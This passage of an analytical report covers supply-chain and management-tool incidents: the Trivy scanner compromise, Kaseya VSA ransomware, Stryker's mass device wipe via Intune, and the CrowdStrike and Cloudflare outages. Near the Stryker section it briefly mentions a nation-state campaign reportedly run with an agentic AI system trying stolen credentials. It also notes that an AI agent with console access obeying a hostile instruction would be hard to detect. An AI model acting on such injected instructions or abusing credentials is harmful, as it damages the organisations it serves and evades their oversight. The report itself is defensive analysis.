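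SolarWinds seems mostly responsible for the attack's reach, because nobody else could see that the finished product differed from its source code. How far the intruders got inside each victim's network depended more on the victim, including how much it had allowed Orion to do.

In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. It accused them of defrauding investors by overstating the company's security and understating known risks. This was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against a security chief. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) covers the case from beginning to end.

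In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims. He held that the accounting controls the SEC had relied on concern financial transactions, not weaknesses in source code or networks. He also thought the SEC had judged the company's first statements about the attack in hindsight. The surviving claims concerned a security statement on SolarWinds' website that described its access controls and password rules. In 2025 the SEC conceded that SolarWinds had implemented several of the practices in that statement, including password complexity rules and role-based access.

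The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, but it never took effect. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same claims again. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said only that it was exercising its discretion. SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, took the outcome as confirmation that his team had "acted with integrity throughout", according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. But the case was about what the company had told investors, and it ended before trial, so the court never decided whether SolarWinds had protected its build server well enough.

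### A poisoned security scanner in 2026

Attackers have since compromised a security tool in the same way. Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security, checks software for known flaws. Many organisations run it automatically whenever they build programs, on machines that also hold the keys to their cloud accounts. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traced the attack to late February, when intruders exploited a misconfiguration and stole an access token from the system that publishes Trivy. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the intruders used those to publish a poisoned version of the scanner.

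They also tampered with the add-on that runs Trivy during automated builds by redirecting nearly all of its existing version labels to malicious code. An organisation that had deliberately stayed on an older version could therefore receive the new code without any sign of a change. The malware searched for secrets before letting the real scan run, so users saw the results they expected. Signatures might have helped in this case, because the genuine changes behind those labels were signed by GitHub, the service that hosts the code, and the intruders' changes were unsigned. However, the automated builds followed the labels without checking for signatures.

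The Trivy team began removing the malicious versions after about three hours, although some users could still get the poisoned add-on until the next morning. In that time, the European Commission received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal update channels. According to *European Commission cloud breach* (2026) by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts on 19 March. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts five days later. By then the attackers had access to the systems behind many of the EU's public websites, and they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to up to 71 clients of the hosting service. A criminal group published the data on 28 March.

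Hartman (2026) reported in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that the wider campaign, which went beyond Trivy, reached more than 1,000 online software environments, according to the security firm Mandiant. The SVR had chosen its Orion victims one by one over several months, but the Trivy attackers automated the first theft, so any organisation that ran the poisoned version could lose its keys within minutes. Such automation can make the gap between the number of organisations exposed and the number exploited far smaller.

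Aqua's commercial product escaped the Trivy attack because the company builds it separately and adds changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review. The delay helped because the attack was discovered within hours. To avoid the first poisoned Orion update in the same way, a customer would have had to wait more than eight months before installing it.

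## Misused commands: Kaseya in 2021 and Stryker in 2026

The SVR had to alter Orion before using it against SolarWinds' customers. An intruder who takes over a management console can skip that step, because the console can already install programs on the machines it manages and erase those machines. In July 2021 a criminal gang used Kaseya VSA, a remote management product, to encrypt files at hundreds of businesses. In March 2026 intruders reportedly used a standard command in Microsoft's Intune console to wipe tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, a maker of medical equipment.

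### From one server to many clients

Miami-based Kaseya sells VSA (Virtual Systems Administrator) mostly to managed service providers. Janssen (2021) explained in *Report DIVD-2021-00002* that VSA can perform almost any administrative task, including installing software, adding users and making backups. A provider runs a VSA server on its own premises or uses Kaseya's cloud version, and installs VSA's sensor on its clients' endpoints. According to Sophos, those endpoints then perform any task the server requests "without question".

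An attack on VSA can therefore spread in two steps. An intruder can use one flaw in the product to get into many providers' servers, then use each server to control the machines of all that provider's clients. The clients did not choose Kaseya and may not know that their provider uses it. A small business that patches all its own computers can still lose its files because of a flaw in its provider's server.

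### The warning in April 2021

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a group of volunteers who look for flaws in widely used software and warn the people at risk. By 2 April 2021 one of its researchers, Wietse Boonstra, had found seven flaws in VSA. The worst, rated 10 out of 10 on the industry's usual severity scale, let an outsider obtain login credentials from a VSA server. Another let an attacker bypass the second login factor. DIVD scanned the internet and found more than 2,000 VSA servers, and it assumed that each belonged to a different service provider. Janssen put the number of potential victims in the millions.

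DIVD told Kaseya on 6 April and wrote to some trusted partners the same day, but it did not warn the providers. Frank Breedijk, who led the case, explained that July in *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure* (Breedijk, 2021) that a secret shared with thousands of customers would probably not stay secret, and that even a vague warning might show criminals where to look. DIVD decided to wait for Kaseya to release a fix.

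Kaseya joined a video call with DIVD the next day and had fixed four of the seven flaws by 20 May. (DIVD's two accounts differ on some of the dates.) Breedijk called the company's response timely and compared it favourably with those of other vendors. But Kaseya did not fix the credentials flaw until 26 June, and then only in the cloud version, which it ran itself. Providers that ran VSA on their own premises were still waiting for the fix on 2 July, 87 days after DIVD first contacted Kaseya.

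Waiting made sense in April, when a fix seemed close and nobody was known to be using the flaws. It became riskier as the weeks passed, because the most dangerous flaw stayed open and the providers could take no precautions against it. The providers could act fast, since most took their servers offline within two days of the attack starting. They would probably have been less willing to give up their main tool for three months because of a confidential tip. DIVD does not explain in either of its accounts how the attackers learned of the flaw.

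### The attack of 2 July

REvil was a ransomware gang that encrypted organisations' files and demanded money for the key. It struck on a Friday, at the start of the American Independence Day weekend. According to Kaseya's *Incident Overview & Technical Details*, the intruders exploited flaws in VSA to get past the login and run commands on the servers, then used VSA's standard functions to deliver ransomware to the endpoints.

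According to Breedijk, the attack used two flaws, one of which DIVD had reported. A Kaseya spokesperson told Fortune (2021) that the attack was "not as simple as a single 0-day exploit". A zero-day, or 0-day, is a flaw that attackers know about but the product's maker does not. Kaseya had known about one of the flaws since April, so the term fits this case poorly.

Kaseya found no evidence that anyone had altered VSA's code. The product installed programs on clients' machines at the server's command, as Kaseya had designed it to do. The defences that might have exposed the tampering with Orion would not have detected this attack, because the finished product matched its untampered source code. Holding back updates would not have helped either, because customers needed an update that Kaseya had not yet released for their version of VSA.

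### How far it spread

On 5 July Fortune reported that Kaseya had identified fewer than 40 affected customers. Kaseya later raised this to fewer than 60, all running VSA on their own premises, and said that fewer than 1,500 businesses had been hit through them. Sophos had evidence of more than 70 affected providers and more than 350 other organisations. Its count of providers is higher than Kaseya's count of all directly compromised customers, so the two must have counted differently or one of them was wrong. By either count, the attackers directly compromised only a few per cent of the servers that DIVD had found.

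REvil claimed to have encrypted more than a million endpoints, according to cyber insurer CFC's *Client Advisory* (2021). If Kaseya's figure of 1,500 businesses is right, that would be nearly 700 machines per business, which seems high for the kind of firm that hires a service provider. The gang also had a motive to exaggerate, because it was demanding $70 million, or about $47,000 per business.

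Kaseya's upper limits on compromised customers and affected businesses work out to 25 businesses per customer. At that rate, an attack through all 2,000 or so servers would have hit about 50,000 businesses. This estimate is rough, because both figures are ceilings and some customers manage only their own computers. Still, it suggests that REvil hit a small share of the businesses it could have reached through the flaw.

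### Switching off the servers

Kaseya responded by shutting down its cloud service and telling customers who ran their own VSA servers to turn them off. Breedijk called this "the nuclear option" and noted that the message came too late for some customers.

DIVD had been scanning for VSA servers since April, so it could help at once. Its volunteers scanned the internet repeatedly and wrote to the owners of any server still online. The scans also collected each server's customer number, which let Kaseya contact the right customer. The number of servers reachable from the internet fell from more than 2,000 to 140 in 48 hours, Janssen reported, and the Netherlands had none left by Sunday afternoon. The risk consultancy Kroll searched on the evening of 6 July and found 25 worldwide.

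How much harm the shutdown prevented is unclear. Kaseya's count of compromised customers grew little after the first few days, which could mean that the shutdown cut the attack short or that REvil had chosen its targets in advance and finished with them on Friday. The fix of 26 June probably also helped. Kaseya found no sign that the attackers had compromised any cloud customer. If the flaw had still been open in the cloud service, they might have reached many more providers through servers that a single company ran.

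The shutdown also deprived providers of the tool they would normally have used to repair their clients' machines, just when those machines most needed repair. Cloud customers lost it too, although nobody had broken into their systems. On 6 July, four days after the attack, Kaseya still had no patch ready and estimated that one was 24 hours away, according to Kroll.

### The wiping of Stryker's devices

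Stryker, a Michigan company with about 56,000 employees, makes hospital beds, surgical tools and implants. It ran much of its internal business on Microsoft's cloud, which includes Intune, a service that lets IT staff control an organisation's laptops and phones from one web page. One Intune command wipes a device remotely, and companies use it when somebody loses a phone or leaves.

On 11 March 2026, Stryker told investors that a cybersecurity incident had disrupted its Microsoft environment worldwide. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) added that the attack had interrupted order processing, manufacturing and shipping but had not affected the company's products. The updates do not mention Intune or say how many devices lost their data.

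The reports that the intruders used Intune came from anonymous sources. On the day of the attack, Krebs on Security (2026) quoted a person with knowledge of it as saying that the intruders appeared to have used Intune to send a wipe command to every connected device. Reddit users who described themselves as Stryker employees said they had been told to uninstall Intune urgently. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) summarises a more detailed report that the news site BleepingComputer published a few days later, based on its own source. According to this source, the intruders took over an administrator's account, used it to create a new Global Administrator account, and wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours.

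A group calling itself Handala claimed a much larger number, saying it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries. Krebs on Security noted that Stryker's own website listed employees in 61 countries. The 200,000 figure would mean between three and four machines per employee, while the sourced figure means about one and a half. The lower number is more believable, though it comes from one unnamed person. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* later stated the 200,000 figure as fact but cited no new evidence.

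Some of the wiped devices seem to have belonged to staff. An unnamed employee told the *Irish Examiner* that anyone with Microsoft Outlook on a personal phone had lost everything on the phone. Employers often require staff to enrol their own phones in a management system before they can read work email on them, and the wipe command may then work on those phones too.

### What later findings confirmed

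For the first 12 days, Stryker said it had found no malware. It corrected this on 23 March, after investigators from the company and the security firm Palo Alto Networks found a malicious file that the intruders had used to run commands and hide their activity. Stryker said the file could not spread. SecurityWeek also reported some indication that the intruders had got in with credentials stolen by an infostealer, a type of malware that collects saved passwords. Early headlines about an attack without malware were therefore too strong, because malware probably helped the intruders get in and stay hidden, even if an ordinary command did the wiping.

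The closest thing to official confirmation of Intune's role is an alert that CISA (2026) issued on 18 March, with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker. Citing the attack on Stryker, CISA urged organisations to guard against activity that "misuses legitimate endpoint management software". Most of its advice concerns Intune, including the use of a setting that requires a second administrator to approve actions such as wiping a device. But the alert does not say that the intruders wiped Stryker's devices through Intune.

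A day later, the US Justice Department described the attack differently, as a "destructive malware attack" on an American medical technology firm. It was announcing the seizure of four websites, including Handala's, and said that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security had used them to claim credit for hacking and to threaten dissidents. The announcement did not name Stryker, and the company's name is blacked out in the supporting FBI affidavit, but the affidavit quotes the message in which Handala announced the Stryker attack, according to a Reuters report carried by CP24 (2026).

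The department's phrase "destructive malware" is hard to reconcile with the use of a built-in wipe command. It may just have been a familiar phrase, since the announcement concerned the websites and who controlled them, and did not explain how the devices were erased. Later sources also disagree about Intune's role. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on Stryker's first-quarter results, stated without qualification that the attackers had abused Intune and wiped thousands of devices. Pomaranski and Human (2026), engineers at the security vendor ThreatLocker, wrote in a June post, *What the Stryker cyberattack teaches us*, that Intune's role remained unconfirmed and that the malicious file had not done the wiping.

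The Intune account is probably right. Two news sites reported it, citing people close to the incident, although both may have relied on the same person. CISA also responded to the attack with a page of advice on securing Intune, prepared with Stryker's help, which would be odd if Intune had played no part. The figure of 80,000 has much weaker support.

### The effect on hospitals

Stryker sent more than 5,000 workers in Ireland home on the first day, according to news reports there. Its electronic ordering system went down, and customers had to place orders manually through sales representatives. Stryker acknowledged that shipping delays had led hospitals to reschedule some operations that needed patient-specific implants. Britain's National Health Service set up a temporary ordering process, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

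American prosecutors described more direct harm in court documents quoted by The Record. Some Maryland hospitals suspended their connections to Stryker for fear that the attack would spread to them. Clinicians had to rely on radio calls and spoken descriptions, and the prosecutors wrote that the attack had interfered with emergency care in some cases.

Stryker said at the time that LIFENET, its system for sending patient data to hospitals, was working normally, and that some hospitals and other companies might have paused their own transmissions. If both accounts are accurate, part of the harm in Maryland came from precautions against an attack that never reached the hospitals. It would be unfair to blame the hospitals, because on the first day they could not know how far the intruders had got. Kaseya had made a similar choice when it shut down a cloud service that turned out not to be compromised.

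The attack had a material effect on Stryker's first-quarter earnings, and the company was still catching up when it reported its second-quarter results. Its chief executive, Kevin Lobo, said this was because beds are slow to make and the factories had lost a lot of production time, according to MedTech Dive. Stryker still expected sales to grow by 8.3% to 9.3% in 2026. The midpoint of that range had barely moved from its earlier forecast, which suggests that the attack delayed sales more than it drove customers away.

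### A flaw and a stolen account

REvil got into VSA through a software flaw, which Kaseya could patch. Stryker's intruders seem to have taken over an administrator's account. Patching every flaw in Intune would not have blocked their commands, because the account was authorized to give them.

This difference also helps explain who was harmed. Every VSA server running the affected version had the same flaw, so REvil could repeat the attack at dozens of providers. The stolen account had authority only over Stryker, so Microsoft's other Intune customers were never at risk from it. Even so, if the cited figure is right, Stryker lost more devices than many service providers manage.

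The attackers also had different motives. A ransomware gang needs its victims' data to be recoverable, because otherwise nobody has a reason to pay. Handala said it was retaliating for a missile strike on an Iranian school, and it had no need for Stryker's data to be recoverable. A victim can restore encrypted files if it gets the key, but it can recover a wiped laptop's contents only from a copy kept somewhere else. REvil could presumably have had VSA delete files just as easily, but it wanted money, so its victims' data survived in encrypted form.

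An attacker who took over an administrator's account at a service provider, or at a company that serves many providers, would combine the reach of the Kaseya attack with the simplicity of the Stryker attack. In October 2026 attackers came close to this at ConnectWise, another maker of software for managed service providers. Providers said that an attacker had used compromised credentials to get into tenants, the separate areas of Microsoft's cloud that hold each organisation's accounts and data. ConnectWise suspended its Cloud Backup service, according to *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (Jones, 2026).

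Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the campaign to a group it tracks as Storm-0940, which sped it up with an agentic AI system called ARTEX. The attackers abused application credentials, which programs use to log in to a service without a person present. AI agents can do the repetitive work of trying stolen credentials against one organisation after another, so an attacker who uses them has less need than the SVR had to choose among victims.

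### Why malware detection misses a genuine command

Security software mostly looks for malicious files and for programs that behave like known attacks. A remote wipe involves neither. The command comes from the organisation's own console, over the usual connection, and from an account with the right permissions. The device then erases itself with code that its maker built in for that purpose. A security product that blocked the command would also stop the IT department from wiping a lost laptop.

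Antivirus products had a better chance of detecting the Kaseya attack because it used ransomware, a malicious program that a scanner may recognise. But the ransomware arrived through software designed to install other programs. Sophos noted that VSA is highly trusted on clients' devices and thought this was probably one reason REvil chose it. Administrators often configure antivirus products to ignore management tools because routine maintenance would otherwise trigger frequent alarms.

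The number of wipe commands at Stryker, and the account that sent them, should have looked strange. It is routine to wipe one phone but unusual to wipe tens of thousands of devices in a morning, especially from a newly created administrator account. A sensor on a single laptop cannot detect this because it receives only one valid command. Only somebody watching the console, or a program that counts the commands it sends, could notice the total. If an AI agent with console access obeyed a hostile instruction, the attack would be hard to detect for the same reason, since the agent's commands would be as genuine as an administrator's.

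Defenders also have very little time to react. Lockheed Martin's staff had time in 2011 to correct their first impression of the intruder. At Stryker, the intruders wiped more than 400 devices a minute, if the reported figures are right. At that rate, they would have wiped about 13,000 devices while an analyst spent half an hour checking whether the commands were legitimate. The wiping reportedly ran from 1 to 4 a.m. local time at Stryker's headquarters, when few people were probably at work to check.

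## A faulty update: the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The largest of the four incidents involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a data file that made its Falcon security sensor crash Windows machines. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, roughly a hundred times the number that intruders reportedly wiped at Stryker. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals lost systems they relied on. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than 90 minutes, but many customers spent days repairing their machines.

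### Two kinds of update

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that Falcon customers got updates by two routes. One was sensor releases, which contain program code and the AI models that help the sensor recognise attacks. CrowdStrike tested each release with automated tools and by hand, installed it on its own computers, and released it to early adopters before offering it to everyone. Customers could choose which machines ran the newest release and which stayed one or two versions behind, so they could wait for other companies to find any faults.

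Rapid Response Content, the detection rules that CrowdStrike sends out between releases to keep up with attackers, went through a much shorter process. After a program called the Content Validator checked each file, CrowdStrike sent it to all the sensors at once. The version settings did not apply to these files, so a bank that kept its sensors two versions behind for safety still got the new rules at the same time as everyone else.

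Each rule determines which values the sensor's code reads and what it compares them with, so a file containing only configuration data could crash code that had been in the sensor since February and had passed its tests.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

The faulty file concerned named pipes, channels that Windows programs use to pass messages to one another and that attackers sometimes abuse. Sensor version 7.11, released on 28 February 2024, added a template for detecting this abuse. A template is a fixed set of fields, and CrowdStrike's engineers write a rule by entering a pattern in each field. When a program creates a named pipe, the sensor collects facts about the event and passes them to a component called the Content Interpreter, which compares them with the patterns.

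The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for 142 days because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the interpreter did not need to read the missing one.

The full sequence on 19 July, as CrowdStrike reconstructed it, was:

1. CrowdStrike published two new rules for the template, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field.
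2. Sensors downloaded the file and loaded the rules.
3. The next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe, the interpreter went to fetch the 21st value.
4. The list had only 20 entries, so the interpreter took whatever came next in memory and treated it as the address of the missing value.
5. There was no valid memory at that address, and Windows stopped the machine.

This is called an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads past the end of a list and gets unrelated data stored there. The sensor's code checked whether the address was zero, which usually means a value is missing. The unrelated data being used as the address was not zero, so the check passed.

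Because Falcon's driver runs in the kernel, the mistake crashed the whole machine rather than just one program. Windows halts the machine after an invalid read in the kernel because other things may also have gone wrong, and continuing could do further damage. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from errors caused by bad content, but according to the Windows crash record, ordinary error-handling code cannot catch this kind of fault.

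Microsoft examined crash reports customers had uploaded and confirmed that CrowdStrike's driver had made an out-of-bounds read and that the content file was present. It did not investigate how the file had led to the bad read, so the explanation about 21 fields and 20 values comes from CrowdStrike alone. There is little reason to doubt that explanation, because it is embarrassing for the company and outside engineers could check much of it against their own crash records. CrowdStrike also said that the flaw did not allow arbitrary memory writes, which would have made it far more useful to attackers.

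### The checks that missed the fault

A mismatch between two numbers sounds easy to catch, and CrowdStrike had several opportunities:

- The tools that compiled the sensor did not compare the number of fields in the template's definition with the number of values the code supplied.
- Developers ran 12 automated test cases on the template. All of them had a wildcard in the 21st field.
- Microsoft's certification programme for drivers tested the sensor with the content files that existed at the time, which could not include one that CrowdStrike would write months later.
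- A stress test on 5 March used a rule designed to match any possible value, so it did not expose the missing one either.
- The Content Validator examined the new file on 19 July, but it compared the file with the template's definition. The definition said 21, so a rule that used 21 fields looked correct.
- The interpreter did not check that the list was long enough before reading from it.
- CrowdStrike had no staged rollout for content files, so a crash on a few machines could not warn it before the rest received the file.

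CrowdStrike also relied on experience. It had released one rule for the template on 5 March and three more in April, and all four had worked. But those rules, like the test cases and the stress test, all had a wildcard in the last field, so CrowdStrike would have learned almost nothing more about that field from hundreds more such runs.

The validator failed for a different reason. It assumed the definition was correct, but the definition did not match what the sensor supplied. To find the error, the validator would have had to compare the file with that instead. SolarWinds' engineers may have had a similar problem in 2020 if they were looking for Orion's flaw in source code that did not contain it.

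Loading the new file on one Windows computer would almost certainly have revealed the fault, since the computer would crash at the next named-pipe event and Windows programs use named pipes constantly. Apparently nobody did this. CrowdStrike wrote that it had released the rules based on the March tests, its trust in the validator and the success of the earlier rules.

Speed is a good reason to shorten the release process when an attack is spreading, but a weaker one for the July file, which was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Nothing CrowdStrike has published suggests that customers would have suffered if the file had arrived an hour later.

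### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27. Only Windows machines that were running sensor version 7.11 or later and were online during those 78 minutes could receive it. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected. It was just after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney, so office laptops in the United States were more likely to miss the file than those in Australia. Servers that ran all night were still exposed.

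If Microsoft's estimate is right, the file reached an average of about 109,000 machines a minute, around 250 times the reported pace of the wiping at Stryker. The estimate cannot be checked against the crash reports that Microsoft later analysed, because they are only a sample from customers who chose to share them. Microsoft also put the total at less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the disruption was disproportionate because Falcon's customers are mostly organisations, including many that run services the public depends on.

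Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet downloaded it. It helped the others much less, because the sensor had already saved the file to their disks. When a crashed machine restarted, Falcon's driver loaded early in start-up, read the same file and crashed the machine again, unless the machine managed to connect and download the corrected version first.

A machine stuck in this loop could not take commands from a management console because it crashed before the sensor could carry them out. CrowdStrike could stop sending the file with one change, but its customers had to start each crashed machine in a recovery mode and remove the file, often by hand and in person. If that took 15 minutes per machine, a company with 10,000 crashed computers would have needed 2,500 hours of work.

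By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the outage, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) acknowledged that some customers might still be affected on 6 August.

The 99% figure compares the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors that were connected with the number connected before the outage, including many on machines that never crashed. CrowdStrike also notes that this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The figure is therefore good evidence that most of the damage was over, but it does not show how many of the 8.5 million machines were still out of action. A business could also remain disrupted after its computers were working again. For example, an airline might still have crews and aircraft in the wrong cities.

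### Who was responsible

CrowdStrike has not denied causing the outage. It apologised "unreservedly", and its president said publicly that the company had done something "horribly wrong". Gizmodo reported that a judge later cited his remark against the company. The dispute is over how much of the harm CrowdStrike should pay for, and how much customers caused by recovering slowly.

Delta Air Lines has pressed this furthest. It cancelled about 7,000 flights, more than any other US airline, and claims to have lost over $500 million. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that Delta depended more on Windows than other airlines did and that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice, according to Fortune (2024). CrowdStrike replied that its chief executive, George Kurtz, had personally offered Bastian help but got no answer.

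Microsoft and CrowdStrike both blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated IT systems and its refusal of help, as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* recounts. But in its analysis of the outage, Microsoft pointed out that a reliability fault like this one can cause widespread trouble when a vendor does not combine its updates with safe deployment practices. This emphasized how CrowdStrike had released the file rather than the Windows design that let a driver's mistake stop the machine.

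Other airlines received the same file and recovered sooner, so the file alone cannot explain why Delta's disruption lasted five days. Greater dependence on Windows would have given Delta more machines to repair, and old systems could have made it slower to restart its operations. Both may have contributed, but the public evidence does not show how much each did. The US Department of Transportation opened an inquiry into the slow recovery in 2024 and closed it in June 2026, as iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reported.

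Delta and CrowdStrike sued each other on 25 October 2024. In its suit, CrowdStrike blamed Delta's negligence for the excessive number of cancellations and delays. In a statement quoted by the trade magazine Security Management, it accused the airline of trying to distract from its "antiquated IT infrastructure". Delta accused CrowdStrike of gross negligence for releasing the file with hardly any testing and no staged deployment. It also alleged computer trespass, claiming that CrowdStrike had installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent.

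On the trespass claim, CrowdStrike maintains that its subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates in order to avoid regulatory scrutiny, which would mean that Delta never knowingly agreed to that method. A customer that accepts updates in general gives the vendor very wide permission. The court may have to decide whether that permission covers an update that bypassed the customer's own settings, a question that applies to any privileged product.

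In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of Delta's case proceed, including the claim of gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge rejected the part of the fraud claim about statements made before the two companies signed their agreement in June 2022, and Delta had already withdrawn its claims under product liability law and Georgia's consumer protection law. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presented the ruling as a defeat for the airline, but its headline was misleading because the central allegations survived.

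Ellerbe's ruling noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have caught the error, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. At this stage she had to decide only whether Delta's allegations would support a case if true, and she did not find that they were true. The allegation about testing is consistent with CrowdStrike's own description of the fault.

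Even if Delta wins, it may recover very little. CrowdStrike argues that the contract and Georgia law cap the damages, and its lawyer expected an award in the "single-digit millions of dollars" at most, which is under 2% of what Delta says it lost. A commentator told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages. Other customers would therefore probably face the same obstacle.

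By June 2026 the courts had dismissed most of the other cases:

- A federal court dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders in January 2026. They did not appeal, and the judgment is final, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*.
- Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike. In June 2025 a judge ruled that a federal law on airline deregulation overrode their claims under state law, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026.
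- In March and April 2026, courts dismissed several suits that shareholders had brought on the company's behalf against its directors and officers.

When CrowdStrike filed its quarterly report in June 2026, Delta's case was still in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. The Justice Department and the SEC had also asked the company for information about the outage and about how it had accounted for certain sales. By then CrowdStrike had recorded about $196 million in expenses from the outage and related matters, after insurance, which was far more than its lawyer expected Delta to win.

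Passengers have also sued Delta for refusing full refunds. In January 2026, a federal judge allowed them to revive some previously dismissed claims, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026). None of these cases has yet produced a judgment on whether CrowdStrike was negligent.

### Cloudflare's outage in November 2025

Much of the discussion after July 2024 concerned the kernel, but sixteen months later a security file caused another worldwide outage through software that ran outside the kernel. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and speeding up delivery. On 18 November 2025, most of its core traffic stopped flowing, in what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019.

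The file belonged to Bot Management, a product that uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or an automated program. The model requires a list of features, the traits used to make that estimate. Cloudflare regenerated this list every five minutes and sent it to its whole network because attackers change tactics quickly. CrowdStrike had given a similar reason for releasing its content files rapidly.

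At 11:05 UTC Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. The change was a reasonable security improvement, but it had a side effect. The query that generated the feature list had always returned each feature once, and it now returned duplicates as well. Cloudflare's traffic software was using about 60 features and had a fixed limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software failed. (Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features. The duplicates must have more than tripled the list if both of its other figures are right.)

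CrowdStrike's interpreter lacked a check on the length of its list. Cloudflare's software had one, and it worked, but the programmers had not specified what should happen when a file failed the check. The program quit, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The websites would have stayed available if the program had ignored the new file and kept using the previous one. A repair therefore has to include both the missing check and a decision about what the software will do when a file fails it.

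Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, those who had set Cloudflare to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors. A failure like this can be harder to spot than a crash because the product keeps running and its decisions look normal.

Cloudflare was also slow to find the cause. It was introducing the database change gradually, so for a while some parts of the database produced good files and others produced bad ones. The network recovered and failed again as the files alternated, which is unusual for an internal fault and made the staff suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down too.

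Cloudflare was staging the change to the database, which is the usual remedy for faulty updates, but it was not staging the file that the database produced. A fault in one part of one system therefore still reached the whole network within minutes. Staging helps only if it covers everything the change affects downstream.

Errors began at 11:28 according to Cloudflare's timeline, or 11:20 according to its opening summary. Staff stopped the bad files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had sent out an older, working one and most traffic was flowing again. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. During the outage, most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, where they normally change their settings, because the login page depended on another product that had failed.

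Cloudflare took more than twice as long as CrowdStrike to stop sending the bad file, yet it finished its repairs the same day. Its servers had not crashed, so staff could replace the file and restart the traffic software remotely. Running outside the kernel probably made this much easier, but Cloudflare also owned the machines, whereas CrowdStrike's file was on computers belonging to thousands of other organisations. The comparison does not show how much each advantage helped, but it does show that a bad file can still spread when the software runs outside the kernel. Cloudflare had another outage less than three weeks later, on 5 December, as the monitoring company ThousandEyes noted.

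## Whether later safeguards would have stopped the four cases

In response to each incident, vendors changed their practices and customers got a list of changes to make to their own. Most of these safeguards suit the incident that prompted them. Whether they would have helped in the other three depends on how the incidents differed.

| | RSA, 2011 | SolarWinds, 2020 | Kaseya, 2021 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
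|---|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | The vendor's store of token secrets | The vendor's build server | The login to customers' management consoles | A data file and the code that read it |
| Attacker | Probably spies | Russian intelligence | Criminals | None |
| Depth | None on customers' machines, but a weaker login check | The Orion server and whatever its passwords opened | Full control of managed endpoints | The kernel |
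| Reach | Perhaps 40 million tokens exposed, one confirmed attack | Up to 18,000 customers exposed, about 100 companies and nine agencies exploited | Fewer than 1,500 businesses, by Kaseya's count | About 8.5 million devices |
| Speed | Nine weeks from RSA's announcement to the discovery at Lockheed | Months | Hours | 78 minutes |
| Time unseen | Probably two weeks or less | Nearly two years at SolarWinds, almost nine months at customers | Attack noticed the same day | Crashes noticed at once, after the fault had lain dormant for 142 days |
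| Repair | New tokens | Rebuilt servers and new passwords, but no way to get stolen email back | Files recoverable with the key or a backup | Machines recoverable, often by hand |

The SolarWinds and CrowdStrike incidents both caused damage through software updates. The SUNBURST malware in SolarWinds' update was quiet and selective, while CrowdStrike's file crashed machines indiscriminately within minutes, so a safeguard that catches one kind of bad update can easily miss the other.

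### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the vendor first sends an update to its own computers, then to a small group of customers' machines, known as a ring, and waits. If those machines keep working normally, the vendor moves on to a larger ring; otherwise, it pauses or withdraws the update.

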